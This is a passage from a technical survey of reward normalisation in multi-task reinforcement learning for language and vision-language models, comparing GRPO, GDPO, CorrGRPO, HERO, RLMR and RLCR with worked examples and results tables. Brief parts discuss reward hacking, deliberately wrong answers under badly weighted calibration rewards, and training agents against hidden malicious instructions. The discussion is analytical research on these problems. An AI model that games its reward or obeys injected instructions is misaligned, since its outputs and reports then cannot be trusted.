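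Feng and colleagues report larger gains in their ablation. "Grounding" means finding when or where something described in words appears.

| Training | Question answering | Grounding in time | Grounding in space | Grounding in both | Tracking | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 67.0 | 31.8 | 87.8 | 27.1 | 48.1 | 62.8 |
| Then GRPO | 67.2 | 46.9 | 86.5 | 34.5 | 65.5 | 62.3 |
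| Then Dr. GRPO | 67.6 | 46.3 | 88.2 | 34.0 | 67.8 | 61.2 |
| Then EMA-GRPO | 69.8 | 49.7 | 89.2 | 38.1 | 73.0 | 64.2 |

EMA-GRPO scored highest in every column, beating the next best method by 1.0 to 5.2 points. The table provides weaker evidence that exact-match tasks crowd out graded ones when the algorithm omits the division. Dr. GRPO was slightly better than GRPO at question answering, as that explanation predicts, but it was also better at two graded tasks, spatial grounding and tracking. The ablation leaves out captioning, so it provides little evidence about free text.

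Another team's results also raise doubts about the size of the gain in question answering. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVLThinkerV2*, trained the same base model with plain GRPO on a filtered subset of OneThinker's data, without OneThinker's supervised fine-tuning. Their model outscored OneThinker on six of nine question-answering benchmarks, including MathVista (78.1 to 77.6), and was close behind on the other three, including MMMU (69.7 to 70.6). These differences in training make this only a rough comparison, but it shows that plain GRPO can reach this level on a similar mixture of tasks.

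*AgentRL* (2025) normalises the advantages of individual tokens within each task to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Across five agent tasks, including online shopping and database queries, the average success rate was 65.0% with the full method and 59.4% without this normalisation. It is unclear from the table whether the 59.4% result also excludes a separate change to how the agent samples actions. If it does, the normalisation accounts for only 1.3 points of the difference.

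### Rescaling the rewards first

*MedGRPO* (2025), a method for medical videos, keeps per-group normalisation but first passes each score x through a logistic curve:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 (x − median) / IQR))

The median and the interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half of the scores, come from the model's answers before reinforcement learning. They are calculated separately for each combination of dataset and task, so a median answer always earns 0.5. Without this step, training collapsed. Accuracy at judging a surgical safety criterion was 2.0%, compared with 89.6% for the full method, and overlap on locating instruments was 0.010, compared with 0.202. The quality of captions for marked regions was about the same.

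*MedGRPO* attributes the collapse to tasks with large rewards dominating the others. But dividing by each group's spread should already have cancelled differences in scale. The format penalty may be a better explanation. On localisation tasks, it multiplies a malformed answer's reward by 0.4. If the run without the curve applied this penalty to the raw overlap, an answer with no overlap earned 0 whether or not it was well formed, so nothing discouraged malformed answers. The curve gives even zero overlap a small positive reward, which lets the penalty take effect. This would also explain why tasks with structured answers collapsed while captions did not.

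### Weighting responses without task labels

Task-level normalisation requires a task label on every prompt. In *HARGO*, Li and Tian (2026) avoid labels by weighting individual responses. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on yes/no questions about data races (a type of bug in parallel programs), factual questions about computing benchmarks, and descriptive questions about programming-language processing.

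HARGO starts from GRPO's normalised advantage A_i. It then computes a confidence value c_i between 0 and 1, which is higher when the reference model considers the response more probable than a running average. The weight of each response is

w_i = |A_i (1 + 0.3 c_i)| / (sum of the same quantity over the group)

In a group of four responses with one correct answer and equal confidence values, HARGO gives the correct answer a weight of 1/2 and each wrong one 1/6, whereas GRPO would give each response 1/4. HARGO therefore emphasises responses that stand out within their group. Because the weights sum to 1 in every group, they do not give each task its own scale.

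HARGO raised the average similarity of descriptive answers from 0.835 under GRPO to 0.856. Going by the accuracies, it correctly answered one fewer of the 185 questions on C and C++ programs, two more of the 157 on Fortran programs, and six fewer of the 182 factual questions. Li and Tian also penalised drift from the reference model half as strongly as in their GRPO run, so the weighting may not have caused these differences.

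### Noise and outliers

Dividing by a task's spread rescales scoring errors along with real differences in quality. In the earlier example where scoring errors made up 80% of a group's variance, the scores had a spread of 0.022. If every free-text group were like that, dividing by 0.022 would give the task as much influence as the closed questions, but most of that influence would come from scoring errors. Task-level normalisation keeps a noisy group's influence small only if other groups in the task have larger spreads.

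Outliers can have the opposite effect. Suppose 5% of responses are malformed and score 0, while the rest have similarity scores that average 0.65 with a spread of 0.05. The spread of all the scores is then 0.15, so ordinary differences in quality count for a third as much as they would without the malformed responses.

Hu and colleagues criticise EMA-GRPO for this sensitivity to outliers and for adapting slowly. Instead, they rank a task's rewards and replace each with the value at the same rank in a normal distribution. This limits the effect of any outlier, but it does not fully equalise the tasks, because tied rewards all get the average of the normal values for their ranks. If half of a large set of rewards are 1 and half are 0, they become about +0.80 and −0.80, with a variance of 0.64. Graded scores without ties have a variance close to 1, so they have somewhat more influence. The full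 system beat plain GRPO on all nine question-answering benchmarks, but it also included separate controls on response length and randomness.

### Opposing gradients

Rescaling a task's advantages changes the length of its gradient but not its direction. With two tasks, giving the gradients equal length is usually enough for both tasks to improve, as in the earlier example with opposed gradients of equal length.

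With three tasks, averaging the gradients can make one task worse even when all the gradients have the same length. Suppose each has length 1, two are identical, and the third has a cosine of −0.8 with them. The third task's reward then changes by (1 − 1.6)/3 = −0.2 per unit of step size.

### Nearly solved tasks and rare ones

*Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that task-level normalisation does not account for how far the model has progressed on each task. If the model has a 99% pass rate on every question in a closed task, the task's rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.10. A single wrong answer in a group of eight then gets an advantage of about −8.8, compared with −2.65 under per-group normalisation. EMA-GRPO would clip this to −5, while TMN-Reweight's difficulty weight would increase it to about −12.8. If the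 verifier rejected a correct answer by mistake, the error would therefore do even more damage than under per-group normalisation.

Estimates of a task's spread are unreliable when the task is rare. Only 120 of the 22,965 questions that Lv and colleagues collected ask for summaries. About half of random batches of 128 questions contain no summary question, and about 70% of the rest contain just one. When there is only one, the task's spread is that group's spread, so the method reduces to per-group normalisation followed by the difficulty weights.

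Balanced sampling, as in *QwenLong-L1.5*, would put about 14 summary questions in each batch if all nine tasks had equal shares. But each of the 120 summary questions would then recur every eight or nine steps, and the model might memorise the answers. A moving average collects more groups without repeating questions, though it needs time to settle. One pass through 8,000 questions in batches of 128 takes about 62 steps. With a decay of 0.99, the starting value would still carry 54% of the weight in the average after that pass, even for a task that appeared in every batch.

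## Scoring one answer by both exact match and similarity

Some training runs score each response twice, once by exact match and once by similarity, and add the two scores. Task-level normalisation cannot balance the two scores, because both belong to the same task. Their balance depends on whether the algorithm adds them before or after normalising, and on whether a high similarity score can make up for a wrong answer.

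### What the total leaves out

Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt, and each answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format. On one prompt the answers score 0 and 1, and on another they score 0 and 2. GRPO adds the points before normalising, so both pairs get advantages of −1 and +1. Liu and colleagues regard this as a loss of information, because an answer that earned both points should produce a stronger signal than one that earned a single point.

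The better answer still gets the higher advantage in both groups. Per-group normalisation removes the difference in scale between the groups' rewards, just as it removes the effect of a reward's unit.

Within a group, answers with different exact-match and similarity scores but the same total also get the same advantage. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. If the total measures how good an answer is, these answers should get the same advantage.

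### Opposed scores shrink the divisor

When GRPO normalises a total, it divides by the spread of the total, which depends on how the two scores vary together. If σ₁ and σ₂ are their within-group spreads and ρ is their correlation, the variance of the total is

Var(r₁ + r₂) = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

The last term, twice the covariance, is negative when answers that do well on one score tend to do badly on the other. The table shows the effect for an exact-match score with a spread of 0.5 and a second score with a spread of 0.4. The last column gives the advantage of an answer whose total is 0.2 above the group mean.

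| Correlation | Spread of the total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.78 | +0.26 |
| 0 | 0.64 | +0.31 |
| −0.5 | 0.46 | +0.44 |
| −0.9 | 0.22 | +0.89 |

The same lead of 0.2 counts more than three times as much in the bottom row as in the top one. So when two scores largely cancel out, the division can amplify noise, as it does when similarity scores are close together. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for normalising scores separately.

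The two scores can nearly cancel only if their spreads are similar, because the spread of the total is never smaller than the difference between σ₁ and σ₂. If the exact-match scores have a spread of 0.5 and the similarity scores a spread of only 0.02, the divisor stays between 0.48 and 0.52 whatever the correlation, and the exact-match score dominates the total.

### GDPO normalises each score separately

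GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, reverses the order of the two operations:

1. For each score, it subtracts the group mean and divides by that score's own within-group spread.
2. It adds the normalised scores for each answer, with weights if the developer wants them.
3. It subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation.

In the two-answer example, totals of 0 and 1 now give −1 and +1 after the second step, and totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and +2. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation preserves this ratio and stops advantages from growing as the developer adds more scores. Without this last step, training occasionally failed to converge.

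One example in Liu and colleagues' paper is wrong. Three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so each totals 1. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these answers nonzero advantages, but the normalised scores are 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 and −0.71, −0.71, 1.41, which cancel exactly. With two equally weighted rewards, the normalised scores always cancel when every answer in the group has the same total, because one reward falls by as much as the other rises. GDPO can separate answers in such a group only if there are at least three rewards or the weights differ.

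Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on their tool-calling task, scoring responses for both format and correctness. They trained each model five times, with four responses per prompt, and reported average percentage scores on a public benchmark.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division | 29.3 | 0 |
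| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3B, before training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

Omitting the division distinguished totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model never learned the format. This is probably because rewards differ by at most 1 in groups where only the format varies, while correctness can make them differ by 6, so the format-only groups had little influence.

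The mathematics experiments used two pass/fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The next table gives unweighted averages over the five benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy: before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long: before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 54.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
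| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 33.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO with every model, but its accuracy was 3.2 points higher with the smallest model and less than one point higher with the other two. With the 1.5B model, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

A third experiment, on programming, included the share of test cases that the program passes as a graded reward. With this reward and a length reward, GDPO raised the pass rate by an average of 2.5 points over four benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had almost equal pass rates, but GDPO's rate of overlong responses was 3.4 points lower and its rate of programs with errors was 1.4 points lower.

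### Separate normalisation in vision-language models

The largest reported benefit comes from image captioning, with three graded scores and no exact-match reward. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split each caption into single assertions. The first score, precision, is the share of assertions that a judge can confirm in the image and that refer to something a person could point at. The second, recall, is the share of the reference caption's assertions that the new caption covers. The third measures clarity, fluency and coherence, and is 0 if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.

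In an ablation on a 3-billion-parameter model, all three scores had equal weights. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well the caption supports answering questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions in pairs.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Scores added, then normalised | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
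| Scores normalised, then added | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

Adding the scores first made the model worse than it was before training. Differences in scale can't fully explain this, since all three scores run from 0 to 1. Caption length may be part of the reason. A short caption contains fewer claims that can be wrong, so the model trained on the plain sum may have reached high precision by covering less. A run that normalised the scores separately but had no control on length produced similar results, with a DCScore of 39.0 and an average length of 81. The table shows only one score per setting, but a gap of 14 points is much larger than the differences in most such comparisons.

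Ye and colleagues explain the gap with the proposition that, under GRPO, an answer's advantage depends only on its total score once the other answers are fixed, so all combinations of scores with the same total get the same advantage. This is true, but GDPO also reduces each answer to one number. Within a group, it ranks answers by a weighted sum of their scores, with each score weighted by one divided by its spread. In practice, GDPO differs in that these weights change from prompt to prompt, so a score that varies little in a group counts as much as one that varies a lot.

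Chen and colleagues combined exact match with a graded score for length. Their model translates an image into a list of facts relevant to the question, then answers from that list alone. A correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus that shrinks as the list gets longer. They report that GDPO improved accuracy by about 2 points over GRPO on average. But for their 7B model with the best preparation before reinforcement learning, the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other on two benchmarks (38.7 and 38.6 on one, 54.2 and 54.1 on the other). The larger gains came after weaker preparation, which fits the observation that GRPO's rewards fell sharply near the end of most runs.

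### A correct answer with a negative advantage

Giving every score equal influence can also rank a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose a judge model marks four of eight answers as correct. One correct answer uses unusual wording and has a similarity of only 0.3 to the reference, while the other three have 0.75. One wrong answer repeats most of the reference but changes the finding, so its similarity is 0.9, and the other three wrong answers have 0.45.

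The raw scores add up to 1.3 for the oddly worded correct answer and 0.9 for the fluent wrong one. After GRPO's normalisation, their advantages are +0.35 and −0.35.

Under GDPO, the correctness scores become +1 and −1. The similarities have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.198, so 0.3 becomes −1.51 and 0.9 becomes +1.51. Adding the two scores gives the correct answer 1 − 1.51 = −0.51 and the wrong one −1 + 1.51 = +0.51. Normalising over the batch cannot change these signs, because the batch mean is zero and the divisor is positive. Training therefore makes the correct answer less likely and the wrong one more likely.

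With the raw sum, a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one, because correctness adds a full point and two similarities between 0 and 1 differ by at most one. After the two scores are normalised separately, a wrong answer outscores a correct one when its similarity is higher by more than 1/σ standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation of the correctness score. If half the answers are correct, the threshold is two standard deviations of similarity, or 0.40 in this group. The highest and lowest of eight scores typically differ by about three standard deviations, so a single badly misranked pair can exceed the threshold. Token F1 misranked two of the earlier chest X-ray answers by more than 0.40.

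The two rewards don't conflict when exact match means literal string matching, because an answer that copies the reference also has the highest similarity. They can conflict when a judge or symbolic checker accepts answers worded differently from the reference, or when the graded score measures something other than similarity, such as style.

A larger weight on correctness can also prevent the reversal. In a group of G answers, two similarity scores can differ by at most √(2G) standard deviations, which is 4 for a group of eight. The normalised correctness scores of a correct and a wrong answer always differ by at least 2. If similarity has a weight of 1, any weight above 2 on correctness therefore keeps every correct answer above every wrong one in a group of eight. For groups of 16, the weight has to exceed about 2.8.

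### CorrGRPO keeps the total and changes the divisor

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the same variance formula but see some merit in its covariance term. When two scores largely repeat each other, this term increases the divisor, which stops the algorithm from counting the same success twice. They object that the divisor also depends on the scale of the scores. In their example, two small scores have a correlation of 0.98, and a third, much larger score is almost unrelated to them. The third score's variance makes up 91% of the total score's variance, so the correlation between the other two hardly affects the divisor.

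CorrGRPO replaces every covariance in the divisor with a correlation and leaves the numerator alone. For two scores, the advantage is

A_i = (total_i − mean total) / √(2 + 2ρ)

In the group of eight, ρ is 0.19 and the divisor is 1.54, so the oddly worded correct answer gets +0.13 and the fluent wrong one gets −0.13. The method multiplies all of a group's GRPO advantages by the same positive number, so it keeps the developer's weights and the order of the totals. It changes only how much each group counts in the batch.

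As a side effect, the scale of the reward matters again because the divisor no longer contains the spread of the scores. Groups with larger reward differences get larger updates, much as in Dr. GRPO. Advantages can also become very large when the two scores are strongly opposed. Suppose four correct answers all have a similarity of 0.4 and four wrong ones all have 0.6. The totals are 1.4 and 0.6, and GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1. The correlation is −1, so CorrGRPO's divisor would be zero without a small added constant. The published code adds 10⁻⁶ under the square root, which would make the advantages about +400 and −400.

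Such groups were probably rare in the programming experiments, where the main rewards depend on one another because a program has to compile before it can run, and run before it can pass its tests. Hu and colleagues trained models on 2,641 programming problems with seven rewards, including a graded reward for structural similarity to the reference program. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks.

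| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3B | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

CorrGRPO did best at every model size, while GDPO did clearly better than GRPO only at 7B. Some of CorrGRPO's gain may come from no longer dividing by the spread, rather than from the correlations. Dr. GRPO also drops that division, but the main experiments do not include it.

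Another experiment rewards an agent for completing a task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. These aims can conflict because an agent that does nothing resists the instructions but fails the task. When CorrGRPO replaced GRPO, a score combining both aims rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for a 3B model, but only from 84.5% to 86.0% for a 7B model, and it fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for an 8B model.

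### Putting correctness first

A developer can also design the reward so that correctness takes priority, instead of adjusting the balance between the scores. The table shows the results of three such designs for the group of eight, along with those of the methods already described. The GDPO row shows advantages before normalisation over the batch.

| Method | Correct, similarity 0.3 | Wrong, similarity 0.9 | Other correct (0.75) | Other wrong (0.45) |
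|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | +0.35 | −0.35 | +1.14 | −1.14 |
| GDPO | −0.51 | +0.51 | +1.76 | −1.76 |
| CorrGRPO | +0.13 | −0.13 | +0.42 | −0.42 |
| Gating | +0.58 | −0.99 | +1.12 | −0.99 |
| HERO | +0.72 | −0.72 | +1.08 | −1.08 |
| RLMR | +0.21 | −0.21 | +1.15 | −1.15 |

Gating adds the graded score only if the answer is correct. A correct answer then gets a total reward of 1 plus its similarity, and a wrong answer gets 0. Gating also makes it safe to normalise the two rewards separately, because a wrong answer's gated similarity can never exceed a correct one's. With gating, GDPO would give the oddly worded correct answer +0.95 and every wrong answer −1.92.

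Liu and colleagues found that adjusting reward weights was a poor way to set priorities. In their mathematics experiments, short responses were much easier to learn than correct ones. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then tried gating, giving the length reward only for correct answers. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 70.3% under GDPO but stayed at 68.3% under GRPO. But the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 4.9% under GDPO and from 0.9% to 10.7% under GRPO.

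The drawback of gating is that a group without any correct answers provides no learning signal. Gating also makes verifier errors more harmful. Many developers add a similarity score so that a correct paraphrase gets some reward even when exact match rejects it, but gating removes that reward.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov et al., 2025) presents HERO, which keeps the graded score for wrong answers but confines it to a narrow range. A verifier divides the group into correct and incorrect answers. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores separately, to between −α and α for incorrect answers and between 1 − β and 1 + β for correct ones. With α and β at 0.1, the lowest-scoring correct answer earns 0.9 and the highest-scoring incorrect one earns 0.1. The paper sets both to 0.05 for problems that are easy to verify and 0.1 for harder or mixed sets.

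A 4B model was trained on 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers a verifier can check. The table gives accuracy in percent on four easy-to-verify benchmarks and on 250 problems whose answers are hard to check automatically.

| Reward | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, best of three weights | 58.7 | 61.4 |
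| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sum did about as well as the verifier alone. Without rescaling, the reward model's scores can outweigh correctness even at a modest weight. On the hard problems, HERO got about 30 more answers right than the weighted sum. But when the training problems were hard to verify, HERO scored 59.0% on the same test, compared with 59.2% for the reward model alone and 58.4% for the verifier alone.

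Most of the benefit came from grading answers that the verifier had rejected, which makes sense if many of them were correct. In a separate check on 750 answers to hard-to-verify problems, one widely used version of the verifier accepted 39% of the correct answers, and a better version accepted 68%. When the verifier rejects every answer in a group, HERO can still favour those that the reward model scores highly.

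However, the narrow band does not protect a group whose eight answers all fall in the same set. Their rewards differ only through the reward model, and per-group normalisation scales those differences up to full size whatever the value of α. The reward model then has as much influence as the verifier has in a mixed group. Tao and colleagues found that training on the reward model alone could severely reduce accuracy. On hard-to-verify problems, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% to below 20%.

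HERO also multiplies each prompt's rewards by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Normalising the rewards within each group would cancel this weight, yet Tao and colleagues report that it added 1.2 points on the easy benchmarks and 3.8 on the hard problems. Their code may apply the weight after normalisation, which would fit their name for it, "advantage reweighting". Otherwise, the gains reflect chance differences between runs.

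RLMR ensures only that an answer that breaks the rules scores below the group average. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *RLMR*, developed it for creative writing, where a reward model rates quality and a verifier checks requirements such as a word limit. Every response that violates a requirement loses the same penalty:

δ = (n v + n γ − Σ r) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses, k is the number that violate a requirement, v is the highest quality score among those k, Σ r is the sum of all quality scores, and γ is the required distance below the mean. In the paper's example, two responses score 8 and one scores 3, and one of the 8s exceeds the word limit. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so the violating response is 1 below the mean.

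The violating response still ranks above the one with a score of 3, so RLMR does not always put compliance first. A bad response that follows the rules gets an even lower advantage than a good response that breaks them. The formula for the penalty also fails if every response breaks a rule, because n − k is then zero, so Liao and colleagues discard such groups. (The row for RLMR in the table of eight answers treats correctness as the requirement and similarity as quality, with γ = 0.1.)

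Liao and colleagues compared RLMR with a fixed average of the two scores, each from 0 to 1. A violating response can never outscore a compliant one under this average either. But if most responses in the group break the rules, the group's mean score is low, and the better violating responses can get positive advantages. The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter model. A judge model gives the writing score, and the last two columns are percentage scores on instruction-following tests.

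| Reward | Writing | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Fixed average | 7.13 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| RLMR, without filtering groups | 7.34 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

Training on either score alone improved one skill and damaged the other, as expected if the two scores conflict within one response. The dynamic penalty did better than the fixed average in all three columns, but about three quarters of the gain in writing came from replacing uninformative groups with new prompts rather than from the penalty.

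### A graded term that need not compete with correctness

All these designs manage a possible conflict. For one kind of graded score, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove that there need not be any conflict to manage. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

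R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probability forecasts. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence gets −0.81.

It might seem that the model could gain by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of 0, which avoids any penalty. To see why this does not pay, suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. Averaging over the two outcomes gives an expected reward of

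p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the best confidence is q = p, which makes the second term zero. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, while an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average.

Damani and colleagues show that the same result holds for rewards of the form λc − S(q, c) under two conditions. The penalty S must be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. And for every probability p, the weight λ on correctness must satisfy

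S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is enough. With λ = 0.5, the best expected reward would be p² − 0.5p. This is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5, so in that range the model would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose than an honest one.

No λ is large enough for the logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, because the left side becomes log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. With λ = 1, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn a higher expected reward than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

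The condition on λ also explains why normalising the two terms separately could undo the guarantee. If correctness has a spread of 0.4 in a group and the Brier score has a spread of 0.2, dividing each by its own spread halves the weight of correctness relative to the Brier score, which is the λ = 0.5 case. Damani and colleagues add the terms first and do not divide by the group's spread, so the weights stay fixed, though their reason for omitting the division is that it might weaken the signal from badly miscalibrated answers.

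The training set for a 7B model had 20,000 questions that each require several facts, and two thirds of them had some or all of the relevant paragraphs deleted. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |

The 0.9-point loss in accuracy is small enough to be chance. On mathematics, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with training only on correctness, while calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with RLCR. Asking the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the fact questions only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward.

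*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also found no consistent loss of accuracy. It trained an 8B model once with each reward. RLCR was more accurate on medical diagnosis (55% against 50%) but less accurate on questions with missing information (17% against 19%) and on programming (27% against 29%). The paper also extended the RLCR reward to lists of answers, each with its own confidence. This version adds up the correct answers but averages the Brier penalties, which gives correctness even more weight than the guarantee requires.

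The proof does not apply to similarity scores. RLCR's graded term scores the model's stated confidence, using the same correctness check that determines the answer's reward. A similarity score grades the answer itself by a different standard, and the answer most likely to be correct is not necessarily the one most similar to the reference.

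## When the two rewards favour different behaviour

Normalisation can give closed and free-text questions equal influence on training, but it does not change which answers each reward favours. Exact match depends only on the final answer, while a graded text reward may also depend on length, coverage, caution or style. A habit encouraged by one reward can spread to questions scored by the other.

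### Four habits, one scan

Suppose a training run includes two questions about the same chest X-ray. The closed question is "Is the left lung normal?", with the reference answer "no". The free-text question is "What is the main abnormality?", with the reference answer "effusion".

The two rewards differ most clearly in how they score hedging. Suppose the model thinks the abnormality is an effusion with probability p and pneumonia with probability 1 − p. If it answers "effusion", its average score is p under both exact match and word overlap (the average of BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1). If it answers "effusion, pneumonia", one of its two words matches and the reference is fully covered, so its overlap score is 0.75 whichever finding is right. Exact match scores this answer 0. Under word overlap, naming both findings scores higher on average whenever the model is less than 75% sure of the likelier one,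 and training makes such answers more common. If the model also starts to hedge on the closed question, it may answer "probably no", which a strict verifier scores 0.

Response length can change even if no reward explicitly includes it. Each update changes the average length roughly in proportion to the covariance between advantage and length within the group. If four of eight responses are correct and average 300 tokens, while the four wrong ones average 200, the covariance is +50 and responses get longer. If the lengths are reversed, the covariance is −50 and responses get shorter. If correct and wrong responses are equally long, the closed question has no consistent effect on length, so it does not counteract any effect from the free-text reward.

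Answer format matters because many verifiers check only the text inside a marked box. Suppose a model answers 90% of closed questions correctly but, after training on descriptions in plain prose, omits the box 30% of the time. If the omissions are unrelated to correctness, its measured accuracy falls to 63%, even though its ability to read scans hasn't changed. The exact-match reward discourages this habit because an answer without a box earns 0.

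Exact match reduces the diversity of outputs by concentrating probability on one answer. As the probability of "no" rises from 50% to 99%, the entropy of the answer falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. Developers want this for closed questions, but a description has many acceptable wordings. If the model becomes equally repetitive when writing descriptions, all eight in a group may be identical and produce no reward gradient.

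### Opposite length trends in one model

The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes training a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on mathematics, counting, grounding (locating objects) and preference prompts in one reinforcement learning run. Answers to reasoning questions grew longer during training, while answers to counting and grounding questions grew shorter. Differences in reward scale cannot explain this, because Xiaomi scaled all rewards to between 0 and 1 and used per-group normalisation. The team found it hard to match the results of separate reinforcement learning on each task.

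The report suggests the opposing length trends as a possible cause, along with differences in difficulty and reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task well). It gives no scores for the separate runs and includes no experiment that isolates length. The type of reward also doesn't explain the trends. Xiaomi scored both mathematics and counting by whether the answer was correct, yet responses grew longer on one and shorter on the other. Response length on counting changed in the same direction as on object location, which used a graded overlap reward.

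Most scores still improved in the mixed run. Accuracy rose from 57.9% to 60.4% on MathVision, a mathematics test, and from 87.0% to 90.4% on CountBench. The overlap score for locating events in videos rose from 38.5 to 50.0. Interference in this run therefore mostly meant smaller gains than separate training might have produced. The main exception was Video-MMMU, a test of knowledge acquired from instructional videos, where accuracy fell from 53.1% to 43.3%. The report does not mention this drop in its discussion of interference.

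The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from StepFun, describes the same split without obvious harm. Over 600 iterations on verifiable tasks, reasoning answers grew longer and perception answers grew shorter, so the average response length rose and then returned to about where it started. The average reward kept rising towards 0.8, and benchmark scores for both kinds of task kept improving. The report attributes the shorter perception answers to the model dropping redundant exploration and becoming more confident in one answer. Opposite length trends can evidently coexist with progress on both kinds of task, although StepFun did not compare this run with separate runs for each kind.

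Differences in response length can also bring back an imbalance in update size. If the algorithm averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, a 2,000-token mathematics answer contributes 20 times as many terms as a 100-token answer about a box. Averaging within each response first gives both answers the same total weight. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), which describes two vision-language models trained on many domains, found that the two methods produced about the same average reward, but averaging within each response made training more stable.

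### Mixed training against specialists

In *One RL to See Them All*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2025) compared training a 7B model for 60 steps on reasoning tasks, on perception tasks, and on both. Their system, V-Triune, uses exact match as the reward for mathematics, puzzles, science, charts, counting and reading text in images, and box overlap for detecting and locating objects. The table gives unweighted averages of their published scores.

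| Training tasks | Reasoning benchmarks | Perception benchmarks | Detecting several objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 46.0 | 57.3 | 33.9 |
| Perception only | 44.3 | 58.9 | 37.4 |
| Both | 46.2 | 59.2 | 38.6 |

The mixed model slightly outscored the reasoning specialist on reasoning and the perception specialist on perception, although only 57% of its training data was reasoning and 43% was perception. Its largest loss to a specialist was 2.3 points, on a test with high-resolution images. In a longer run with a 32B model, answers to puzzles grew longer while answers to detection questions stayed short, so the two tasks could share parameters without converging on one answer length.

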